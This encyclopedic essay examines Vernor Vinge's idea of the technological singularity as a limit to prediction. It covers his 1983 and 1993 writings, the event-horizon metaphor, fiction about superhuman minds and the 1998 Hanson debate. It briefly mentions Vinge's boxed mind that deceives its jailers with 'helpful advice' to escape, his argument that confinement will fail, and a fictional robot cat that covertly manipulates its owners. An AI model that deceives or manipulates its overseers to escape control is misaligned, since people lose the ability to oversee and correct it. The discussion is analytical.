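# The Technological Singularity as a Limit to Prediction

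## What Vinge claimed in 1983 and 1993

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which technology produces minds more intelligent than any human. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea that name in the early 1980s. His unpredictability claim was that people who live before such minds exist cannot foresee what comes afterward, and perhaps could not understand it if someone told them. Other writers have since applied the word to the general acceleration of technology, or to a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. Vinge used it more narrowly to mean the creation of superhuman intelligence (a mind, of any construction, that clearly exceeds the best human minds across most intellectual work), and he held that the unpredictability followed from it.

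Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Vinge, Vernor*. He had been publishing stories since 1965. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He reasoned then that once a machine matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the results would be "in some sense unknowable".

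### The 1983 column

Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He later listed it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a point as "impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole, and people would no longer be able to understand the world.

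Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had already run into the problem. They could no longer write a realistic story about an interstellar future, he argued, because superhuman minds would arrive long before starships. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough that the world would still be intelligible. But the difficulty of writing such fiction is weak evidence about the actual future, and Vinge made his fuller argument ten years later.

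### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. The essay's core argument has four steps.

1. Technology can produce superhuman intelligence. Vinge named four routes: a computer that is "awake" and smarter than people; a large network that wakes up together with its users; interfaces so intimate that the person using them counts as superhuman; and biological improvement of the brain. Any one would do, and he took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence.
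2. It will happen soon. The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge expected success within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.
3. Progress will then speed up, because greater minds will be driving it. They will also create still greater minds, in less time.
4. Existing models of the human future will fail. The singularity is the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

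Vinge accepted that the first step might never happen. He mentioned Roger Penrose's and John Searle's philosophical arguments against thinking machines, and a minority view among researchers that single neurons compute far more than most people supposed. On that view, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvements. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever become conscious.

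In the rest of the essay, Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, competition will make it happen, and that confining the resulting minds will not work. He then turned to intelligence amplification (IA), his term for using computers, networks and interfaces to raise human ability instead of building a separate artificial mind. He had hoped IA would offer a clearly safer path but admitted that he hadn't found one. He closed with the best outcome he could imagine, in which humans become their own successors, and found even that deeply strange.

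Vinge varied in how strongly he stated the fourth step. In *Singular Visionary*, he told the magazine editor Kelly (1995) that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." Three years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), and thirteen did. In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years more, and the second was that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this milder position "still very credible" and said his intuition still supported the stronger one, though he had no decisive argument for it.

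### Why progress would speed up

The third step rests on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, and natural selection tests a variation by letting its bearer live or die, which takes a lifetime. In Vinge's phrase, "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can run the test in their heads. A person who wonders whether a branch will hold can picture the fall without climbing the tree. This lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines running the same sort of "what if" at much higher speeds would bring about a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

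Vinge was still using the comparison in a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death. He said Palaeolithic hunters must have seemed uncannily quick to the animals around them, because predators that rely on natural selection take far longer to learn to hunt new prey. He also recalled studies of the Slammer computer worm, which by his account reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world in about 20 minutes. He thought a superhuman mind living on a network might grow at a similar pace. He therefore refused to rule out a "hard take-off", a transition completed in about a hundred hours, though he found it frightening and most of his friends thought it terribly unlikely.

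Hanson questioned Vinge's argument in 1998. He read it as the claim that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he asked what "progress" was supposed to mean. Economists' usual measures, such as the growth rate of world output, did not seem to him to fit the claim. Even someone who accepted it would need to know how much extra progress a given gain in speed produces before concluding anything about timing.

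The comparison has another gap. When humans began to imagine outcomes, testing became faster, but the method also changed, because people could try an idea in their heads without trying it in the world. A faster simulator uses the same method people already have, and it has the same weakness. An imagined test is only as good as the imaginer's picture of the world, which has to be corrected by experiment. Vinge's argument is therefore most convincing for work that consists mainly of thinking, such as mathematics, software and the design of better minds, and less so for work that has to wait for cells to grow or metal to fatigue.

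### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superior intelligence, only one of which is defined by speed alone. That kind, weak superhumanity, is a mind like a human one that runs much faster. His example was a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and who, over years of its own time, devises "helpful advice" that happens to set it free. He added that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. This is plausible because one week outside would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, and Vinge held that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

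Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running many times faster: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, because the dog would only have more time to think a dog's thoughts. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He also suggested that a strongly superhuman mind might communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech or writing, copy and merge pieces of its self, and enlarge or shrink its self-awareness to suit the problem at hand.

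The unpredictability claim depends heavily on the distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind would think faster than its observers, but its thoughts would be ones a human could also have, so a patient person could in principle follow its reasoning afterwards, step by step. The argument for acceleration requires only this weak kind. The claim that people could not understand the result at all requires the strong kind, and Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence stopped at the weak one. The dog example shows that a gap in understanding exists between dogs and people, but it can't show that another exists between people and a higher intelligence, and several of the 1998 commentators doubted that one does.

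### The word and its physics

Both the word "singularity" and the idea of a runaway are older than Vinge's use of them. In a memoir of his friend John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased in one sentence a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" (Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*). Vinge recognised this unknowability as close to his own, but thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge's singularity would be caused by a mind smarter than a human. Vinge took the idea of the runaway from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", able to surpass any person at every intellectual activity, could by definition design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". The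 first such machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge objected to the picture of the machine as a tool, remarking that humans are not the tools of rabbits.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or irregular in some other way. Templeton (2004), in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, gave the standard example, 1/x. Its value is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it has no value at zero. But a singularity need not involve anything infinite. A V-shaped graph has a value at its corner but no slope, because the slope jumps there from −1 to +1. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, used this broader sense when he described a singularity as a place "where some regularity property is lost". He had already conceded in 1998 that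 the worst thing about the word was its suggestion of something going infinite.

An exponential curve, the usual picture of technological growth, has no singularity of either sort. It gets steep but is smooth everywhere. Extending a chart of computer speeds therefore cannot reveal Vinge's singularity, which requires an event, the arrival of a new kind of mind, after which the old regularities no longer hold. Templeton objected that even this makes the change sound too sharp. He argued that the origin of language was a transition of comparable size, and that no one could point to the second at which it happened.

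General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, puts a singularity at the centre of a black hole, where the equations give an infinite density. Physicists generally take the infinity as a sign that the theory stops working there. The singularity is distinct from the event horizon, the boundary around the centre from inside which nothing, including light, can escape. The theory still works at the horizon. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it, but observers outside would receive no information from inside.

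The two images support different claims. At a singularity the model fails for everyone, whereas at a horizon the model may still work but observers on one side cannot see the other. Vinge's 1983 comparison was to the singularity at the centre, and in 1998 he explained the metaphor as a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to take over. The singularity fits a claim about forecasting better than the horizon does, because people can forecast events they cannot yet observe if their models work. They forecast next Tuesday tolerably well, for example, though no signal from it has reached them.

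The horizon metaphor captures one thing that the singularity metaphor misses, because a horizon is opaque from outside but uneventful to cross. Vinge told Orban that at the 1982 panel, the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec said the transition would be smooth for someone who took part in the change and grew more intelligent along with it: "I intend to ride that curve".

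### How "event horizon" became the label

Vinge did not use the phrase "event horizon" in the 1993 essay, where he described science-fiction writers as feeling "an opaque wall across the future". It was in use by the end of that year, when the guest editor who introduced *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version of the essay in *Whole Earth Review*, wondered whether humanity was approaching a "metaphorical 'event horizon'" beyond which everything becomes unrecognisable. During the 1998 exchange, Vinge accepted "prediction horizon" as part of his meaning. But in a post that September headed *Singularity*, he wrote that the horizon metaphor did not seem appropriate for a change as large as that from embryo to child. He may have been thinking of the ordinary horizon, which recedes as a walker approaches, since he granted that the image had the merit of implying continuing change.

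The inventor Ray Kurzweil probably did most to spread the phrase "event horizon". Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, wrote of "the event horizon of the historical Singularity", and Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, insisted that the metaphor had always referred to the horizon, not to a point of infinity. He argued that people can reason about the world after the singularity, just as physicists reason successfully about the insides of black holes that none of them has visited. The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted writers on the singularity into three schools, called Vinge's the "Event Horizon" school, and described its thesis as the original meaning of the term "singularity". Vinge did not object to the phrase, and in 2008 he told Orban that he stood "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people.

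The meaning of "event horizon" has since changed again. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He then described the 2030s, when people would still love their families and intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant. A black hole's event horizon prevents anyone outside from seeing in and anything inside from getting out, and Altman evidently used the term to mean that there is no way back.

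## Writing characters more intelligent than their author

In the 1960s, as a young author trying to sell a story, Vinge first met the problem he described in his 1983 column. In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his "Bookworm, Run!", whose hero is a chimpanzee named Norman. Surgeons have raised Norman's intelligence to about the human level and, according to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, an experiment has added a wireless link to his brain. The review site The Alexandrian compares the effect to having Google in one's head, along with the files of the Defense Department, the CIA and the FBI.

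Norman reasons about as well as a person does, so an author can write him. His knowledge is enormous, but the author can look up whatever fact a scene needs. The obvious sequel would have given a human being the same treatment, but Vinge never wrote it.

### Campbell's letter

Vinge once tried "something similar" and submitted it to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge described the rejection in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), in a passage reproduced on *Vinge law*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong.

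Campbell had held a version of this view for decades. The critic Alexei Panshin writes in *Man Beyond Man* that when the young writer A. E. van Vogt proposed a novel with a superhuman hero, Campbell told him that nobody could tell a superman's story from the superman's viewpoint unless the writer was a superman too. Most writers at the time agreed. The narrator of Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935), for example, is an ordinary man devoted to a superior being he does not understand.

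Van Vogt got round the objection in *Slan* (1940) by making his superman a nine-year-old boy, on the run and ignorant of his own kind. Campbell admitted that the trick had proved him "100% wrong", and he passed it on in a letter to another author, Clifford Simak. Campbell reasoned that a superhuman child must go through a stage when it is less capable than a human adult and another when it is about equal. An author can portray those stages and win the reader's trust, which then carries over to the final stage that nobody can portray.

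Vinge drew much the same moral from his own rejection. He concluded that an author should keep supermen offstage, or write about them while they are children or in disguise. (He added a possibility that Campbell had never mentioned to him, the senile superman, which he had enjoyed in an episode of the television series *Quark*.)

But he also drew a conclusion about the world from writing "Bookworm, Run!", which he had begun with "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" only to find himself "precipitated over an abyss". He decided that writers would meet the same abyss whenever they imagined creating intelligences greater than their own, because extrapolation breaks down there. He wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. The best that writers could do was to "creep up on the Singularity, and hang ten at its edge".

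### Vinge's ways round the problem

This conclusion brought two kinds of science fiction that Vinge enjoyed into conflict: hard science fiction, which tries to keep to plausible science, and the grand history of the future in Stapledon's manner. In a 2003 interview, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he was sad to see interstellar empires pass to the post-human era, since neither he nor his readers were post-human. In a comment he added to the 1993 essay the same year, he wrote that space adventures could be sorted by how their writers dealt with superhuman machines, and that writers had a "bag of tricks" for keeping such machines out of the plot. The simplest trick is a great disaster, like the nuclear war in his 1983 column, and his own fiction has subtler ones.

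*True Names* (1981) is a novella about hackers who meet in a virtual world and hide their identities from one another. Vinge told Kelly that the idea came to him in the late 1970s, when a stranger started chatting to him over the university's computer and he ended the conversation by claiming to be a "personality simulator". The hackers' enemy, the Mailman, answers messages only after long delays. It turns out to be a program that runs too slowly to pass for a person in live conversation, so Vinge never has to write such a conversation. Two of the hackers seize so much of the world's computing power that they briefly become something like gods. Vinge describes how far their awareness reaches, then returns them to ordinary human minds with only a human memory of what it was like.

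In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vernor Vinge skips the Singularity. The characters have travelled into the future inside stasis fields, bubbles in which no time passes, and those who come out after the twenty-third century find an Earth with no people on it. Some blame an alien attack, and others think humanity turned into something greater. Even the last travellers to leave, who saw the most of the acceleration, left before the end. The reader therefore gets evidence only from before and after the event. The main plot is a murder among the survivors, which a human detective can solve.

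*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) makes the limit part of physics. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes its galaxy as divided into four concentric zones. Intelligence cannot exist in the Unthinking Depths at the core. The Slow Zone, which surrounds them and includes Earth, allows only limited machine intelligence and no faster-than-light travel. The Beyond, farther out, has superhuman machines and faster-than-light ships, and minds become godlike in the Transcend at the edge. Vinge told Prometheus (1999), a libertarian science-fiction newsletter, that a superhuman being that entered the Slow Zone would "either die or have to suspend operations or become dumber". He described the zones to Blaschke as "a very tunable restriction on progress". He could limit intelligence as much as a scene required and still give his characters an empire to cross.

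The great minds of the Transcend, called Powers, do appear in this novel. They send messages, act through a human agent and destroy civilisations. The peoples of the Beyond cannot follow a Power's thoughts, but scholars of a discipline called applied theology study what Powers have done and advise on how to deal with them. Their advice is unreliable but better than nothing. The novel thus contains a form of the forecasting that Vinge, in his strongest statements, called impossible.

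The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place entirely within the Slow Zone. Its characters regard superhuman intelligence as one of civilisation's "failed dreams" and never learn that the region of space they live in makes it impossible. Vinge told Prometheus that if the singularity didn't happen, people might see the hopes of the 1990s the same way in about 70 years. In *Rainbows End* (2006), he resorted to disguise. A character named Rabbit, who may be an artificial intelligence, appears only as an animated figure, and Vinge never reveals what Rabbit is.

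### What four other authors show and withhold

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), an American military supercomputer has lost interest in strategy and lectures to scientists instead. Lem writes out whole lectures, with real arguments, including one that living things are only the means by which the genetic code keeps transmitting itself. He doesn't reveal what Golem thinks about when it isn't addressing people, or why it finally falls silent. Golem also explains that it has to simplify itself to be understood at all, which gives Lem an excuse when a passage sounds like something a very clever human might have written.

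Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) takes the risk that Campbell warned van Vogt against. Its narrator, Leon Greco, receives an experimental drug for brain damage, and each further dose makes him more intelligent. At first Chiang shows feats that a reader can follow, such as Greco's escape from the CIA. Later Greco designs a private language and reports seeing patterns that connect everything he knows, but Chiang never quotes the language or describes the discoveries in usable detail. The reader learns what Greco says his thoughts are like, but very little of their content. Chiang then introduces a second man who has had the same treatment and who defeats Greco. Their contest lets readers see which man wins, even if they could not judge either mind alone.

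Greg Bear took the opposite approach in *Blood Music*, published as a story in 1983 and as a novel in 1985. A biologist makes some of his own blood cells intelligent and injects them into himself to smuggle them out of the laboratory. They rebuild his body, then spread and transform most of North America. Bear describes the changes to flesh and landscape, often from the viewpoint of people the cells have not absorbed. The cells converse with one scientist in short, simple sentences, but Bear shows almost nothing of their civilisation, which by then is far larger than the human one. Vinge later cited the book as an example of a hard takeoff.

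Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) covers a longer period from a similar vantage point. Three generations of one family live through the years in which post-human minds take the planets apart and turn them into a shell of computers around the sun. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the singularity notes that the witnesses stand outside the process and keep their essential humanity, even though some of them have been copied into computers or brought back from the dead. Stross shows the dismantled planets, the refugees, and an economy that no one can join without ceasing to be recognisably human, but not what the builders are thinking. One superior mind appears throughout in the kind of disguise Campbell used, as the family's robot cat, which seems to be a pet until the reader learns how long it has been manipulating its owners.

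Bear and Stross describe many consequences of superhuman thought but show hardly any of the thought itself, while Lem and Chiang write mostly about the mind and give it little effect on the world. None of the four could include a thought beyond human reach, because a person wrote every sentence. Readers notice that such thoughts are missing. In the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, a critic discussing an anthology was somewhat surprised at how few of its stories conveyed the singularity's "ultimate estrangement". The critic was sure of only one, Stross's "Nightfall", which later became part of *Accelerando*.

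### How far an author can cheat

Yudkowsky generalized Campbell's verdict into a rule he named Vinge's law, which holds that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. An author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would really think. (The law's counterpart outside fiction, Vinge's principle, concerns predicting what a more capable agent will do.) The rule is not absolute, because an author has several advantages over the character.

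The author's most obvious advantage is time. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or 1.8 million seconds, so a character who finds the answer in two seconds is thinking roughly a million times faster than the author did. The imprisoned mind in Vinge's 1993 essay thinks at the same speed. The method is slow, though, because one minute of continuous thought at that rate would take the author more than seven years of full-time work.

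An easier method is to use hindsight. A contributor to the question-and-answer page *How does one write a character smarter than oneself?* advises starting from the final revelation and writing the story backwards, and another points out that the author can invent a problem to fit a solution, while the character has to solve the problem as given. A detective who deduces a murderer's name from a wet umbrella looks brilliant, but the author knew the murderer first and added the umbrella afterwards. Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters, which *Vinge law* summarises, adds that an author can plant useful objects in earlier chapters and can decree that a plan works, whereas many plans that sound excellent fail in real life.

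Authors can also borrow knowledge from experts, as recommended in *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, from the writers' podcast Writing Excuses. A physicist, a lawyer and a chess master who each spend an afternoon on one scene can give a character more ability than any of them has alone. The podcast's hosts also suggest holding back a character's method until later, as heist stories do. If the author never reveals the method, it can be anything, even one that nobody could think of.

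Yudkowsky wrote of his own list, "You cannot get something for nothing." Time, hindsight and expert help all put more human thought into the character than one person could produce on the spot. They suit weak superhumanity, but they can't produce an idea that no human could have had, which strong superhumanity would require. Showing results without the reasoning works for a mind of any power, because it conveys nothing about how that mind works. An author can write that a machine cured ageing without knowing how it did so.

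### From fiction to forecasting

Vinge moved from "no author can write this character" to "the world will pass beyond our understanding" in one paragraph. The first claim is nearly true, given what the techniques for writing such characters leave out. But it isn't enough to support the second, because forecasting is a different task from writing a novel.

A novelist who gives a character a brilliant speech has to write the speech, but a forecaster can often predict an outcome without supplying such particulars. No novelist in 1990 could have written out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1994. But the problem had started to look approachable by 1990, and a mathematician who followed the field could have put a sensible probability on someone finding a proof by 2020. The mathematician could also have predicted with confidence that no one would find a counterexample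 small enough to check by hand. Neither forecast required knowing the proof.

Vinge's remark about Twain supports the case for forecasting more than Vinge intended, because Twain foresaw a result without being able to do the thinking that produced it. He came close to predicting television in an 1898 story about a device, based on an inventor's plans, that let people watch distant events over the telephone network. He knew nothing of the electronics that would later make television practical. H. G. Wells similarly foresaw nuclear weapons in *The World Set Free* (1914), where aircraft destroy cities with atomic bombs, 24 years before anyone discovered nuclear fission. He was wrong about how the bombs would work, since his go on exploding for years, but right about the source of their energy and the scale of the destruction.

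Part of Vinge's difficulty was with storytelling rather than knowledge. He told Blaschke that writers constrain superhuman minds so that they can still tell a story about "human-size characters", and the Prometheus interviewer described the singularity as the point after which nobody can tell meaningful stories about people. Such a future could still be easy to predict. If a machine killed everyone and covered the Earth with solar panels, the next thousand years might be quite predictable, but a novelist would have no people to write about. The older convention that Panshin describes adds another confusion, because it took people's inability to understand a superman as the main evidence of his superiority. A writer who defines a superior mind as one that people can't understand will fail to write one because of that definition.

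The comparison with fiction also understates the forecaster's difficulty. Writers choose what their superhuman characters want. Bear decided how his cells would treat people, and Chiang decided that Greco would care more about beauty than about saving the world. No reader can prove either of them wrong. A forecaster cannot choose a real mind's goals, and may leave the outcome that matters off a list of possibilities because nobody thought of it. Assigning a probability to each listed outcome is then not much use.

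Vinge's inference has a serious argument behind it that doesn't depend on novels. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, which no one can predict scientifically, because anyone who could predict a discovery in full detail would already have made it. The paper *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity on the border between what Popper accepted as "technological prediction" and what he attacked as "prophecy". Popper's argument also covers ordinary human discoveries, so it cannot by itself show that superhuman minds would bring a special kind of unpredictability. However, a mind that made discoveries much faster would make the existing kind considerably worse.

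Campbell's letter does establish that nobody can write out in advance the ideas of a strongly superhuman mind, so a forecast that depends on those ideas fails too. A forecast can still succeed if many different ideas would lead to the same result, as many different proofs would have settled Fermat's theorem. Twain and Wells had an advantage because people already wanted to see distant places and to destroy their enemies, and the two writers were predicting how people would do so. A similar forecast about a superhuman mind would require knowing what it wanted, or finding a result that it would bring about whatever it wanted.

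## What "unpredictable" means in the claim

Vinge called the world after superhuman intelligence impenetrable, opaque and unknowable, but didn't define these words. A forecaster needs to know what he was ruling out. Most of the people who pressed him on this did so in the 1998 exchange.

### The 1998 exchange

Hanson organised the exchange because conversations about the singularity tended to wander before anyone had properly tested an idea. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, announced it on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would greatly extend human abilities and lifespans. Each commentary could be up to 1,500 words long. Vinge would reply to the commentaries, and then anyone could join a two-week debate on the list, from 6 to 20 September. The thirteen commenters included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Michael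 Nielsen and Yudkowsky. Hanson listed another 21 people who were invited but did not comment, including I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

Vinge remarked that this group most often doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In his earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind.

Bostrom complained that writers used "singularity" for at least three separate ideas, which he called Verticality (very rapid change), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. If superintelligence arrived and change became very rapid, but people could still predict a good deal, we could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misjudged how predictable it would be. Bostrom thought this was purely a question about words, but worth settling so that people did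 not talk past one another. Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that superhumanity was "the essence of the Singularity", which favours the second description. Unpredictability is then a claim about the event, and it could be false.

### Five things the claim could mean

Consider the state of the world economy twenty years after the first superhuman AI. Someone who calls it unpredictable could mean any of these things:

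- Nobody can foresee the details, such as what people will buy and which firms will make it.
- Forecasts of it will be much less accurate than ordinary twenty-year forecasts.
- No state of the economy is likelier than any other.
- Nobody could ever acquire the knowledge needed to forecast it, whatever evidence they gathered.
- People could forecast it correctly but would not understand what they had forecast.

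The claim about details is true of every economy. Nobody in 1998 could have listed the best-selling phone apps of 2018, but an economist could have correctly predicted that a smaller share of the world's workers would be farmers by then.

The claim about accuracy is more interesting. At 3% growth a year, an economy is 1.8 times as large after twenty years, and a forecaster who allows for anything between 2% and 4% gets a range of 1.5 to 2.2. During the debate, Hanson considered a much faster case, in which computers dominate the economy and their total power keeps growing at its current rate. He guessed that the economy might then double every two years, which would make it about 1,000 times as large after twenty. A forecaster who takes that case seriously, along with ordinary growth and a complete collapse, must allow for anything from almost no economy to one 1,000 times as large. That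 range is too wide to be of much use to a pension fund, but the forecaster may still have reason to think some parts of it much more likely than others.

### Even odds

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable. He defined an event as predictable to the extent that we rightly give its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. His example was the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the information available beforehand justified a very high probability that he would.

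Predictability is therefore a matter of degree, and information theory provides a way to measure it. The uncertainty of a forecast, in bits, is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.

Suppose a forecaster divides the possible sizes of the economy into ten bands. If she has no reason to prefer any of them, each gets 10%, and the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Now suppose that she has good reason to put half the weight on one band, and she spreads the other half evenly over the remaining nine, so that each gets 1/18. The uncertainty falls to ½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 18, or 2.58 bits. An even spread over six bands has exactly the same uncertainty, so she has in effect cut the list from ten outcomes to six. Her favourite band will still be wrong half the time. (On the last day of the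 debate, the commentator Mitchell Porter announced that he had discovered what would really happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.)

The word "rightly" matters in Nielsen's definition because anyone can write down unequal numbers. Physical law gave Nielsen grounds for some of them, since it rules out certain outcomes for any intelligence. He was less confident about examples like the economy, and wasn't sure anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, since they are hard enough to forecast within existing societies.

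Even so, the claim that no outcome is more likely than another cannot be true of every outcome. The outcome "the economy is larger than today's" can be divided into "up to ten times as large" and "more than ten times as large". If all three have the same probability p, then p = 2p, because the two parts make up the whole, so p is 0. By the same argument, "the economy is no larger than today's" also has probability 0. But the economy must be either larger than today's or not, so those two probabilities must add up to 1.

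A forecaster can avoid the contradiction by giving even odds over only one list of outcomes, but her forecast then depends on which list she chooses. With two outcomes, larger or no larger, growth gets a probability of 50%. If she divides "larger" into the same two parts as before, growth gets 67%. A more careful sceptic might refuse to give any probabilities. That position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that the outcomes are equally likely. Even this sceptic has to accept that a larger economy is at least as likely as one more than ten times as large.

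### Impossible in principle

Bostrom took the unpredictability claim to mean that nobody *could* know much about the world after the singularity, which is stronger than the claim that nobody does. New evidence might improve an even-odds forecast if people merely lack the knowledge now, but not if the knowledge is impossible in principle. Bostrom objected that people who believed the stronger claim would have no reason to try to steer the outcome.

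Claiming that nobody can ever know what follows the singularity takes much more proof than saying "I don't know", because it means ruling out every source of evidence, including theories of intelligence, experience with less capable machines, and knowledge of what the builders intend. Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge supplies part of the proof. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg, another of the thirteen commentators, later gave a talk on the argument to the Oxford Karl Popper Society. He concluded that Popper's point about knowledge still stands and severely restricts what anyone can say about the long-term future. But he thought that other parts of Popper's critique required too much precision or certainty, and that forecasters could get round them by working with probabilities. So forecasters may still be able to estimate the size of a future economy, even though they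 can't list the inventions it will depend on.

### Prediction without understanding

Bostrom also wrote that people might predict the future without understanding it. For example, they might foresee that superhuman minds would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, but be unable to work out what physical arrangement would do this or imagine what the pleasure would feel like.

Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, suggested that human beings might dissolve into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist observed only a modest increase in gross national product. A forecast of that increase could be accurate to the nearest percent and still omit nearly everything a person would want to know.

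Prediction doesn't seem to require understanding even now. Finney (1998) pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom would otherwise catch them. A butterfly probably understands nothing, but its instincts embody a model of the world that is right about this one aspect of human behaviour. Conversely, people can understand how a lottery works without being able to predict the numbers. Showing that people could not understand a superhuman civilisation would therefore not prove that they could predict nothing about it.

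### A wall or a fog

In 1993, Vinge described a wall across the future. Hanson replied that he saw no wall, only the usual fog of possibilities, which new kinds of minds might thicken somewhat.

Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, had already turned this disagreement into a precise question that July. A forecast gets harder the further ahead it looks, whenever it is made. The stronger claim is that there is a special time S, and that a forecast made before S about a time after S is harder for some extra reason. Suppose S is 2040. A forecast made in 2015 about 2035 and one made in 2025 about 2045 both look twenty years ahead. They should be about equally hard if there is only fog, but the forecast about 2045 should be much harder if there is a wall.

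Hanson was answering Eugene Leitl, who had argued that the range of possible developments "suddenly explodes" near the singularity, and that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied that there was a vast region of predictability between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. He also asked why the explosion should be sudden, as it would have to be for the singularity to be a wall to prediction.

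Nobody knows the date S when superhuman minds would arrive, and Vinge's own range ran from 2005 to 2030. This uncertainty would make even a sharp drop in predictability at S look gradual from today. Suppose a kind of forecast comes true 80% of the time before S and 30% of the time after it. For a year by which there is a 10% chance that superhuman minds have arrived, the forecaster should expect to be right 75% of the time. At a 50% chance this falls to 55%, and at a 90% chance it falls to 35%. A gradual decline in expected accuracy therefore can't settle whether the drop at S is sharp or gradual.

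A gradual loss of foresight can look like an abrupt limit if change is fast enough. The difficulty of forecasting probably depends more on how much will change than on how many years ahead the forecast looks, which is why a medieval peasant could say more about farming two decades ahead than a modern programmer can say about programming. In September, Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might well appear within a billion years, and that its world would be very hard to envision. He thought Vinge's claim was radical because it put changes of that size into a few years. If Vinge was right about the speed, forecasters would lose foresight so quickly that it would hardly matter whether the loss was gradual or abrupt. If he was wrong, superhuman minds might arrive without making a twenty-year forecast much worse than it is now. So the dispute about foresight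 depends heavily on Verticality, Bostrom's term for this very rapid change, which Vinge described as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence.

The singularity might also make only some parts of life unpredictable. Nielsen suggested that superintelligent machines might have no interest in dominating people and might occupy some niche that people hardly use. Human affairs would then be about as predictable as before wherever the machines left them alone. An economist might be able to forecast spending on haircuts reasonably well, but not spending on computation.

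### Whose horizon?

The writer Damien Broderick reported in his commentary that Sandberg had distinguished several meanings of "singularity". One was the "Prediction Horizon", the date after which people can't predict or understand much because things have become too weird. Another was the "Transcension", in which people become something completely different and unknowable. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous idea because it encouraged people to stop asking questions.

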